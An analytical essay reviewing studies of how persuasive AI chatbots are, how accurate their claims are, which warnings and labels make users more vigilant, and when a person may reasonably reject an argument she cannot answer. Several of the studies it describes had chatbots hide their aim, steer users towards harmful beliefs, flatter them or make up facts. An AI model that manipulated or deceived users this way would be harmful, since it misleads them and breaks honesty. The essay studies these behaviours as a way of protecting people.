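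This is a strong correlation, but the restricted AI and the coached debaters don't fit it well. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to about five. The restricted AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters probably compensated in some other way, perhaps by choosing their claims better.

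### More claims and more errors

The experimenters told the models to rely on information because of an earlier study by the same group. In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* on conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 models about 707 political positions. They randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

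The models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims to be accurate. But when instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. At these rates, 25 claims would include about twice as many accurate ones as 10 claims would, but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

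The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one condition, the experimenters told a model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

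As with the conspiracy theories, listeners barely held false claims against the persuader. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Not every study finds that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, it was no more persuasive overall than a plain instruction to persuade. With GPT-4.1 it was less persuasive, raising support for the chatbot's side by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for the plain instruction.

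That result is weaker evidence against the idea that the number of claims matters, because some models may state many facts without any such instruction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer chatbot made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 for the chatbot in the 2025 study, although both were given the same persuasion prompt. The comparison was not controlled, but it suggests that listeners now have more to check.

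### More good reasons, or more than anyone could check?

There are two ways to explain why people moved further when they heard more claims. The first is that they were responding to more good reasons. Several pieces of evidence should usually change someone's mind more than a single piece would, and a listener who hears 37 claims is more likely to hear one that answers her own doubt.

Alternatively, the claims may have come faster than people could assess them, and people may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

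Psychologists proposed the second kind of explanation long before chatbots. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), Petty and Cacioppo argue that people judge a message on its merits when they are willing and able to examine it closely. Otherwise they rely more on simple cues, such as the number of arguments. Someone who can give nine arguments for a policy has probably studied it, so relying on the number is fairly sensible with human speakers. It is much less sensible with a chatbot that could give nine arguments against the same policy just as easily.

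An older experiment comes close to separating the two explanations, because it varied the length of a message while keeping its content nearly the same. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, first asked 120 students to list what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done to protect it. A week or two later, the students read an interview in which a graduate student gave three arguments against environmental protection. The arguments were either strong, with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak. Both kinds came in a short version and a wordier version about twice as long.

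The students rated their opinion from 1 (very favourable to protection) to 15 (very unfavourable), so a higher number means the interview persuaded them more. Their average before reading it was 2.2.

| Students | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed little | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Listed a lot | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Length persuaded the students who had little to draw on, while the quality of the arguments made no significant difference to them. The students who had more to draw on responded to quality but not to length. We would expect this if people rely on quantity when they can't check the arguments. But each average comes from only 8 to 14 students, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant for quality but fell short of significance for length. The students also read a page of text without time pressure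 or conversation.

Knowledge made some difference with chatbots too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI led human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledgeable people may have noticed more of the weak claims, because they had more beliefs to compare them with. But they had probably also heard more of the good evidence already, so the AI would have had fewer new reasons to give them. Either explanation could account for the smaller lead. The difference between the groups is small, and the AI still had a clear lead among the people best able to check it.

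How long the effects lasted may also be a clue, because Petty and Cacioppo predict that opinions based on simple cues fade sooner than opinions based on the merits of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This gives some support to Mercier's view that persuasion mostly fails. The AI kept a larger share of its effect (14%, compared with 5%), which counts slightly against the idea that quantity alone impressed its listeners. But both remaining effects were so small that the comparison is imprecise. If the AI had also kept only 5%, its effect would have been about 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

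People didn't notice which speakers were inaccurate, which is the strongest evidence that they had more than they could check. But this doesn't show that they were counting claims. A false statistic can be a good reason to accept a conclusion for someone who has no grounds to doubt it, so people could have considered every claim carefully and still been misled.

A better test would vary the number of claims and their quality separately, while keeping the speaker, length and speed the same. Some participants could hear ten relevant facts, while others hear three of those facts and seven true ones that have little bearing on the policy. The seven less relevant facts should add almost nothing if people respond to reasons, but should make the second case nearly as persuasive as the first if people respond to quantity.

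A second test would keep the claims the same and give some people much more time. If people had simply been overwhelmed, extra time should make weak cases less persuasive and leave strong ones about as persuasive as before. The results from the restricted AI can't settle this, because it gave people both more time and fewer claims.

### Checking a few claims out of many

Whichever explanation is right, nobody can check 37 claims during a conversation of ordinary length. The conversations with human and AI persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. At a minute per claim, checking all 37 would take more than twice that long, so a careful listener has to choose which ones to check.

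Even a few checks can reveal an unreliable speaker. Suppose 11 of the 37 claims are false. That is about 30%, the estimated rate for the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions in the 2025 study. A listener who checks three claims at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one false one, and five checks raise the chance to 85%. These chances depend mainly on the share of false claims, so a speaker can't escape source vigilance just by saying more.

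Saying more does make it easier to hide a single false claim. Three random checks have a 60% chance of finding the one false claim among five, but only an 8% chance among 37. A listener does better to check the claims the conclusion depends on. If the driver's assistant gave her 37 facts about the mountain pass, she could look up the snow forecast and ignore the history of the road. But she has to know which facts matter, which is harder on an unfamiliar subject, and checking them doesn't tell her what the assistant left out.

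She could ask the assistant to keep its answers short, which would leave her less to check and more time to think. That would not make the assistant harmless, though. The restricted AI still made about 12 claims per conversation and changed people's minds as much as the coached debaters did.

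## A campaign chatbot that reveals its instructions: which warnings make people more vigilant?

People who can't check every claim can still decide how much to trust a speaker if they know something about that speaker. Some governments now require companies to supply part of this information. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required them to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Supporters of such rules hope that people will think more critically about what the system writes as a result.

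In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested this hope in the week before the rule took effect. They compared a label identifying a chatbot as an AI with a longer warning that also revealed what the chatbot was trying to do.

### One chatbot, three introductions

Each of 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with the same chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers instructed it to persuade people with facts and to hide its aim, using a prompt from the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They presented the conversations as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They chose 60 policies on which the earlier chatbots had been relatively persuasive, so that there would be some persuasion for a warning to reduce. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two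 to six rounds of messages with the chatbot.

One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with an "AI-generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the conversation. The third group's card also warned that the chatbot would try to change their opinion. It stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. The chatbot had no information about which card a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt to the warning.

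| | No label | AI label | AI label and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support for the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of persuasion (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Anger (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |

The first row gives raw averages, and the others are estimates that allow for participants' initial support.

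### Labels that identify an AI

The AI label made almost no difference. After adjustment for initial support, the labelled group moved 0.06 points more than the unlabelled one. An ordinary significance test could only have shown no clear evidence of a difference, which might just mean that the study was too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an *equivalence test* to check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

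Before collecting data, the researchers decided to treat the two groups as practically equivalent if the label changed persuasion by less than 3.7 points either way. Their tests ruled out a change that large in either direction, since each limit was about three standard errors from the estimate. The 90% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 2.1. The label may have had some effect, but probably no more than about a sixth of the chatbot's influence.

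Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but they learned little from it. In every group, 98–99% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing an AI label.

But labels also make little difference when they tell people something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the same message to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Without an attribution, 31% of readers thought an AI had written it and 39% thought a person had. With the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written it.

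On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points. Support differed by 0.1 points between the AI-labelled and unlabelled versions, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.8 points. The label raised the share of people who believed an AI wrote the message by 64 percentage points. If the label affected support only through that belief, the belief is unlikely to have reduced support by more than about 2.7 points (1.7 divided by 0.64). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it.

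Older readers were an exception, responding about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label also described the model as an expert, which may have reassured some readers who would otherwise have doubted an AI.

Studies of conversations also suggest that the speaker's identity matters little. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that a chatbot weakened such beliefs even when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots can weaken conspiracy beliefs about health despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. Seeming like a machine may therefore make a chatbot somewhat less persuasive, but not enough to cancel its effect.

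### What people did when they knew the purpose

Participants who saw a warning about the chatbot's purpose moved 6.8 points less than those who saw only the AI label. Estimated movement was lower on all 60 policies. Afterwards, 79.1% of the group remembered the warning. If it affected only those participants, it reduced their movement by about 8.6 points.

Participants who knew the chatbot's purpose also seem to have examined its arguments more closely than those who saw only the AI label. They scored 0.49 points higher on the counterarguing scale, on which participants reported whether they had looked for flaws, argued against the chatbot in their heads and thought of contrary information. In the transcripts, 15.5% of them typed a phrase of open disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the label.

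Perceived manipulation rose by 0.62 points but stayed below the middle of the scale. Anger rose by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, and stayed near the bottom of its scale. This counts against the idea that people were simply resisting out of annoyance. They also did not leave the conversation early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group.

These measures don't prove that counterarguing caused the smaller shift, because participants reported their counterarguing after rating the policy again. Someone who noticed that her opinion had hardly changed might have inferred that she had been arguing back. Participants who had read that the chatbot was trying to change their minds may also have been reluctant to report that it had.

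### A speaker's identity and its motive

Sperber and colleagues hold that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, which may explain why the two warnings worked so differently. People learn from an AI label what kind of speaker they are dealing with, but little about its benevolence, since the same model can work for its user or for a campaign. If they are told its purpose, they learn its motive and can allow for it, as they would for an adviser's commission.

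The driver, for example, would have a new reason to doubt her assistant's advice about Saturday if she saw a notice that its maker had instructed it to move bookings to that day. An "AI-generated" banner would not give her a new reason, because she already knows the assistant is a machine.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people interpret a message differently when they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. For example, a shopper may enjoy a sales assistant's compliment but see it as a sales technique once she realises that he compliments every customer. In the campaign experiment, awareness of persuasion was 0.71 points higher among people who saw the purpose than among those who saw only the AI label.

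Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, revealed a chatbot's motive in more detail and found an even larger reduction. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for everyday advice. The researchers had secretly instructed it to steer people towards a harmful belief. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

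After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open any of these replies to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the hidden incentive described. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective without the warnings and 3.3 points with them.

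Participants' ratings of the chatbot fit the explanation based on motive. Average trust in its good intentions was 5.0 out of 7 without the notes and 3.5 with them. The notes also lowered ratings of how ethical it was much more than ratings of how capable it was.

Participants with notes rarely challenged the chatbot's motive, though. Of their 1,927 messages, 28.4% disputed the content of the advice, 4.6% challenged the chatbot's intentions, and about 40% showed no resistance. A user can apparently go along with a conversation politely while giving the advice little weight.

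This experiment can't show that revealing the motive made the difference, because the notes also named the tactics, explained how they might work and described what a better assistant would have done. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested automated methods for detecting manipulative strategies on conversations with 1,035 people, and the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. If the tactics contribute little to persuasion, naming them may protect people less than revealing the motive. But the automated methods may have been bad at recognising tactics.

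Smith and colleagues had that difficulty too. Two of them labelled the tactics in 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. The team therefore took the notes from the plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply. Software built to protect real users would usually have no access to such a plan, so it would probably make more mistakes and might be less effective.

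### A warning about flattery

A warning can also describe how a chatbot behaves without revealing what anyone wants from it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

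Some participants saw no label, and others saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The simple AI label had no detectable effect. The two fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but had no statistically significant effect on how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

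This seems to be a problem for the explanation based on motive, since the warning gave people a good reason to discount the chatbot's agreement. One possible answer is that participants didn't need to trust the chatbot to keep a view they already held. Someone who already thought her friend was to blame could discount everything the chatbot said and still think so. The campaign chatbot, by contrast, had to change people's views.

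Another possibility, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, is that flattery works through feelings, since the warnings did not make people feel any less understood or cared for. They also suggest that people may accept that flattery misleads others but doubt that it misleads them.

However, the evidence for a gap between perception and influence is weaker than it looks. The two fuller warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, and lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, although only the effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the margins of error for belief in being right include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20. So, unlike the equivalence test in the campaign experiment,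 this study does not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

### Noticing tailored advice

People can also notice how a chatbot is influencing them and still not resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discuss their ranking with an AI, and then rank the companies again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance. For half the participants, the AI connected its arguments to details such as their age, job, income and values.

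These participants noticed the tailoring, rating it 5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39 among the others. They also said the AI had influenced them more (5.20, compared with 4.46). But they were more likely to change their ranking (59.2%, compared with 35.0%), and on average they moved closer to the AI's. They trusted the AI about as much as the other participants did.

This result is easier to reconcile with the explanation based on motive. A good financial adviser tailors advice to each client, since a retired person and a 25-year-old may have good reasons to choose different investments. Noticing that a message is tailored therefore gives a listener no particular reason to doubt the speaker's benevolence.

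Participants didn't know that the AI received each of the six rankings equally often and could connect any of them to the user's life. Its recommendation was therefore no evidence that one ranking suited a user better than another, although the facts it mentioned about the companies could still be relevant. If participants had known this, they might have discounted its advice, as people did in the campaign experiment. This is a guess, because Rahman and colleagues did not test such a disclosure.

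### Why motive may be only part of the explanation

Even in the campaign experiment, some participants probably knew the chatbot's purpose without being warned. The researchers had presented the conversation as campaign outreach, and the group that saw no label already scored above the middle of the scale, on average, for awareness of persuasion. The longer warning may have worked partly by keeping participants aware of that purpose, since its banner stayed on the screen throughout.

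It also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. This is evidence of dishonesty as well as of a motive, and people might reasonably discount a speaker more for concealing an interest than for having one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all the parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed.

The debunking chatbot in *Just the facts* still reduced conspiracy beliefs when people knew its aim. Concealment could help explain why, but the two findings may not conflict, because the campaign chatbot was also still about half as persuasive after the warning as before it.

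Disclosing a motive can backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research on conflicts of interest in which disclosure led people to give biased advice too much weight, or made them feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Warnings may also lose their effect once people have seen them many times. A campaign could also publish a harmless-sounding version of its instructions, and users would have no easy way to find out, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want purpose disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

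### Less persuasion is not the same as better judgement

A warning that halves persuasion may leave people with less accurate beliefs. In the campaign experiment, an automated fact-checker rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate, so the disclosure mainly reduced the influence of true information. Participants had reason to be somewhat sceptical, because the chatbot chose its facts to support one side. But the experiment didn't measure what they would have concluded from a fair account of the evidence, so we can't tell whether halving the shift was too much, too little or about right.

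The same kind of disclosure would also apply to speakers with good intentions. If a health ministry used a chatbot to encourage vaccination and truthfully published the chatbot's instructions, people might become less willing to accept accurate medical advice. They might also think worse of the ministry, since participants in the study who saw the campaign's purpose found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

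Smith and colleagues also can't measure whether people rejected good advice, because every chatbot in their experiment had a harmful objective. A participant who rejected all the advice without thinking would have looked perfectly vigilant. Testing this would have required an honest chatbot with the same notes. Ibrahim and colleagues used only a flattering chatbot and had no independent judgement of which participants were in the right. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose a task with no correct answer. Gallegos and colleagues asked readers how accurate the messages seemed, but did not compare accurate messages with inaccurate ones.

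*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* comes closest to measuring the downside of vigilance, because its main outcome was how much people still agreed with a misconception after talking with a chatbot. The chatbot was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, so doubt about a speaker's motives can make a false belief harder to correct. In the stronger of the two treatments, ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness fell by 0.31 standard deviations, willingness to have AI challenge one's opinions again fell by 0.20, and general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10.

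However, that study did not test whether the same doubts would protect people from a chatbot that promoted misconceptions. None of these experiments tested the same warning both on chatbots that argue for true conclusions and on chatbots that argue for false ones. Researchers would have to do that to find out whether a warning helps people tell true conclusions from false ones or only makes them harder to persuade.

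## A user who rejects an argument she cannot answer: when is that reasonable?

A person who is hard to persuade may still be judging well. Suppose a user has $40,000 in a savings account that pays 2% a year, and her assistant gives four reasons to move it into a bond fund. The fund yields 4%, according to a page the assistant links to. If both rates lasted ten years, she would end up with about $10,450 more in the fund. Interest rates will probably fall, which would reduce what her account pays and make the fund's bonds worth more. And her bank lends to coal mines, which she should not help to finance.

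She thinks about this for an evening and can't find anything wrong with it. Then she replies, "You could make anything sound good", and leaves her money where it is.

A user who rejects an argument she cannot answer may doubt that her failure to find a mistake means very much, without claiming to have found one. A friend might call this irrational, on the grounds that anyone who rejects a conclusion should be able to say which premise or step of the reasoning she rejects.

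### Theories that all seemed proven

The blogger Scott Alexander once agreed with a friend who complained that people lack the skill of believing valid arguments. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019) explains why he changed his mind. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different history of the ancient world and found it obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously right, until the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again.

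Alexander escaped by reading other eccentric historians. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and others had still more theories. The theories contradicted one another, so most had to be false, yet each seemed practically proven. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe professors of archaeology instead. He calls this attitude *epistemic learned helplessness*.

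The user could test herself in a similar way by asking the assistant to argue that she should leave her money in the account. If she finds this argument equally convincing, she has learned that a false argument can convince her, since the two conclusions can't both be right. If it seems much weaker, her judgement about such arguments may be better than she thinks.

Alexander limits his policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, though he thinks people who are easier to out-argue should apply it more widely. He also thinks that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to fall for homeopathy or terrorism, but are the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

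He also doesn't recommend that people keep whatever belief they started with. He defers to archaeologists and approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated and reviewed them. The user has rejected the assistant's advice without saying whose advice she would take instead.

### How much it means to be convinced

Alexander writes that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true, and he should stick with what he believed before. If the two are nearly but not exactly as convincing, it is weak evidence, and by Bayes' rule he should change his belief only slightly.

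Suppose the user initially thinks there is a 30% chance that moving her savings is right. An ordinary adviser's case for moving would convince her 60% of the time when moving is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. In 1,000 such situations, moving is right in 300, and she is convinced in 180 of them. It is wrong in 700, and she is convinced in 70. So if she is convinced, the chance that moving is right rises to 72% (180 out of 250).

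A highly skilled arguer might convince her 95% of the time when moving is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. She would then be convinced in 285 of the 300 situations where moving is right and 630 of the 700 where it is wrong, so her being convinced would raise the probability that moving is right only from 0.30 to 0.31 (285 out of 915).

An arguer could reach a 90% chance of convincing her by choosing among many false cases. If each case has a 10% chance of convincing her, independently of the others, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 22 would. The arguer would also need to know which one to use.

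The same calculation works for other starting beliefs:

| Belief before hearing the case | After an ordinary adviser convinces her | After a highly skilled arguer convinces her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

If the skilled arguer's figures are right for her assistant, the user is right to barely change her mind when she finds its case convincing. But her confidence in its conclusion should stay at about 0.3, not fall to zero. Alexander overstates his own policy when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person was right.

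A probability of 0.3 can also be high enough to make checking worthwhile. If the assistant is right, the fund would pay her about $800 more in the first year. An hour of research that settled the question would therefore be worth about $240 to her on average (0.3 × $800), even ignoring later years. Her doubts about the assistant are a reason not to act on its argument yet, but she should still look into it.

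### Doubting the support for a conclusion

If the user learned that the fund's manager was under investigation for fraud, she would have a reason to think that moving her savings was a mistake. Learning that her assistant is a very skilled arguer gives her a reason to doubt that she has good grounds for moving them, but no reason to think that moving them is a mistake. Philosophers call the first a *rebutting* reason and the second an *undercutting* one.

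Higher-order evidence is often undercutting. The philosopher David Christensen imagines someone who solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that he has taken a drug. It makes 80% of people so bad at logic that they nearly always get such puzzles wrong. The drug doesn't affect him, and his reasoning was perfect. Christensen thinks he should still become much less confident in his answer, because he can't tell that he is unaffected.

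Jeremy Fantl (2018), in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, uses this example to explain why people may sometimes set aside an argument they find convincing. He calls this *bracketing* the argument. A listener who brackets an argument still counts the fact that she found it convincing as evidence, but not its premises and reasoning. If she can't reliably judge arguments of that kind, that fact gives her very little evidence for the conclusion.

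Roger White objects that people's evidence normally includes the premises they reason from, not just the fact that a conclusion seems right to them. The man in Christensen's example reasoned correctly, so it seems wrong to treat him as if he had guessed. Fantl answers that even if White is right about this man, a novice who lacks the training to evaluate an argument isn't reasoning competently when she accepts it, so she isn't ignoring competent reasoning if she rejects it.

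This reply seems right, but it applies only where the user is a poor judge. She may be unable to assess a theory about interest rates but still able to read a fund's yield on its website. She can't tell these cases apart just by noting that the assistant is clever.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the flaw

Fantl also holds that people can know a conclusion is false even after they have spent time on an argument for it, found every step compelling and failed to find a flaw. Few people can say exactly where Zeno's arguments against motion go wrong, but everyone knows that things move. Fantl thinks people can have this kind of knowledge about disputed questions too, such as whether psychic powers exist.

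One approach, which follows Tom Kelly, is to ask what best explains a listener's failure to find a flaw in an argument. The conclusion might be true, or a clever person might have produced a misleading argument whose flaw she can't detect. The second explanation is often better when the argument relies on methods she doesn't know well. Someone with little training in statistics should expect some misleading statistical arguments to seem flawless to her, so she learns little from failing to find a flaw in one. An expert who finds no flaw should take the conclusion more seriously, because she would probably have noticed a mistake.

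Oddly, this means ignorance can make it easier to keep one's knowledge. Fantl accepts this, and points out that experts will find far fewer misleading arguments flawless. His principle also requires the listener to have good support for her belief from evidence she can judge. For example, someone who knows about global warming from the scientific consensus can keep that knowledge when she meets a technical argument against it that she can't assess.

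The user with the savings account can't rely on this entirely, because she doesn't know that moving her money would be a mistake. Someone who gives a conclusion a probability of 0.01 will only rise to 0.06 after finding an ordinary adviser's argument for it convincing. The user starts at 0.3, so she can stay near 0.3 only if finding an argument convincing is very weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

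Fantl discusses another case that helps to show when evidence a person can't rebut is weak. A surgeon tells a patient that he has broken a bone in his wrist. His employer sends him to the company doctor, and on the doctor's desk he sees his X-ray with a note on it that says "No visible fracture." He can't read X-rays, but he still can't ignore this one, because if the bone is broken, an X-ray that would convince most people it isn't is surprising. But if he had been certain that the company doctor would produce such evidence whatever the state of his wrist, the X-ray should hardly change his mind.

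So the user needs to consider whether the assistant would have argued for moving her savings even if moving was wrong, not just whether it could have. Suppose nobody has told it what to recommend, and it recommends moving in 80% of the cases where moving is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. The recommendation alone should then raise her belief that moving is right from 0.3 to 0.63. If she also finds its case convincing, but like the skilled arguer it would convince her 95% of the time when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, her belief should rise only slightly further, to 0.64.

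Her reply therefore gives her good reason to ignore how convincing the argument is, but not to ignore the advice. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the researchers had assigned the chatbot a side, so its position was no evidence that the side was right. The same would be true if a fund company had instructed the user's assistant to sell its products, but she would need a reason other than the assistant's fluency to think that it had.

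### Judging the adviser instead

If the user can't judge the argument, she can try to judge whether the assistant is a good adviser on this subject. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

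According to Goldman, an argument can justify a listener's belief directly or indirectly. It does so *directly* if she has good grounds for its premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion, and *indirectly* if she infers from the way someone argues that this person knows the subject. For example, if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, a novice can reasonably favour the first even if she can't assess the answers. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can display both without knowing more.

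The user's doubt about the assistant weakens the indirect support for the conclusion. The direct support doesn't depend on how impressive the assistant is, so it remains to the extent that she can examine the premises and reasoning herself.

She might also ask a second chatbot. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds nothing if the second adviser is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right. In the extreme case, a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says provide no more evidence than he does alone.

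Suppose the first assistant's recommendation has raised the user's belief to 0.63. If a second chatbot agrees with 90% of the first one's right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones, its agreement should leave her belief at 0.63. If it agrees with 90% of the right ones but only 40% of the wrong ones, its agreement should raise her belief to 0.79. Two copies of the same model are likely to be closer to the first case.

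Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, but a reader who can't assess the trials still has some reason to look at who paid for them. The user could find out whether her assistant's maker has a deal with the fund.

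### The same reply can protect any belief

Suppose an investor has given her savings to a fraudster who reports a 2% profit every month. She believes there is only a 1% chance that he is dishonest. An assistant explains that honest investments almost never produce such steady returns. She can't find a flaw in this argument, but she says, "You could make anything sound good", and leaves her money with him.

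If she treats the assistant as a highly skilled arguer, her belief stays at 0.01. The calculation preserves her false belief as well as it would a true one. An observer who heard only this reply couldn't tell whether either woman was being careful or closed-minded.

Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle in a lecture in 1972. As Rodrigo Borges recounts, Gilbert Harman discussed a version of it in 1973, and Kripke published his own in 2011. It is now known as the *dogmatism paradox*, and runs roughly as follows:

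1. If I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading.
2. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
3. So once I know something, I should disregard all future evidence against it.

Each premise seems plausible, but the conclusion seems absurd. Harman answered that new evidence can take away someone's knowledge. Suppose a client knows her fund manager is honest, then reads that the police have arrested him. Even if the arrest was a mistake, she may no longer know that he is honest, so she can't dismiss the report on the grounds that she knows it is misleading.

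This answer helps only people who look at the new evidence. Someone who has decided in advance never to listen won't encounter the report that would have shaken her confidence. Fantl accepts that people should normally be unmoved by arguments they know are misleading, but he thinks knowledge survives only some of the arguments against it. His advice is also meant for people who really do know, but the fraudster's client would follow it too, because she is sure that she knows.

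A sceptic can reduce this danger by applying the same discount to arguments she likes. Suppose the user hears one case for moving her savings and an equally convincing case for leaving them. If she treats both cases alike, her belief that moving is right should stay at 0.3. If she treats the case for moving as the work of a skilled arguer but the case for leaving as ordinary advice, that belief falls to 0.07. She has become far more confident in what she was already doing, although the two cases were equally convincing.

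Belief bias can also make people see flaws in sound arguments against their own views. If the user had found a flaw in the assistant's case, she should have asked whether she would have noticed the same flaw in a case for keeping her account.

### Arguments against the person

The user's reply also resembles an *ad hominem*, which rejects what someone says because of who is saying it. This is a fallacy when the listener can examine the premises and reasoning herself, but not when she has to take the speaker's word for them.

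Fantl discusses someone who hears an argument that smoking is harmless and knows that tobacco companies pay the people who believe it. He is inclined to think that listeners should sometimes discount an argument for bias, even though its quality might seem independent of the motives behind it. He admits that he has no decisive argument for this.

The calculation with the skilled arguer suggests when a user can reasonably reject an argument she cannot answer. The arguer's motive and skill can both make the user more likely to find a false case convincing, so they matter as long as she is relying on the fact that it convinced her, but not for any premise she has checked independently.

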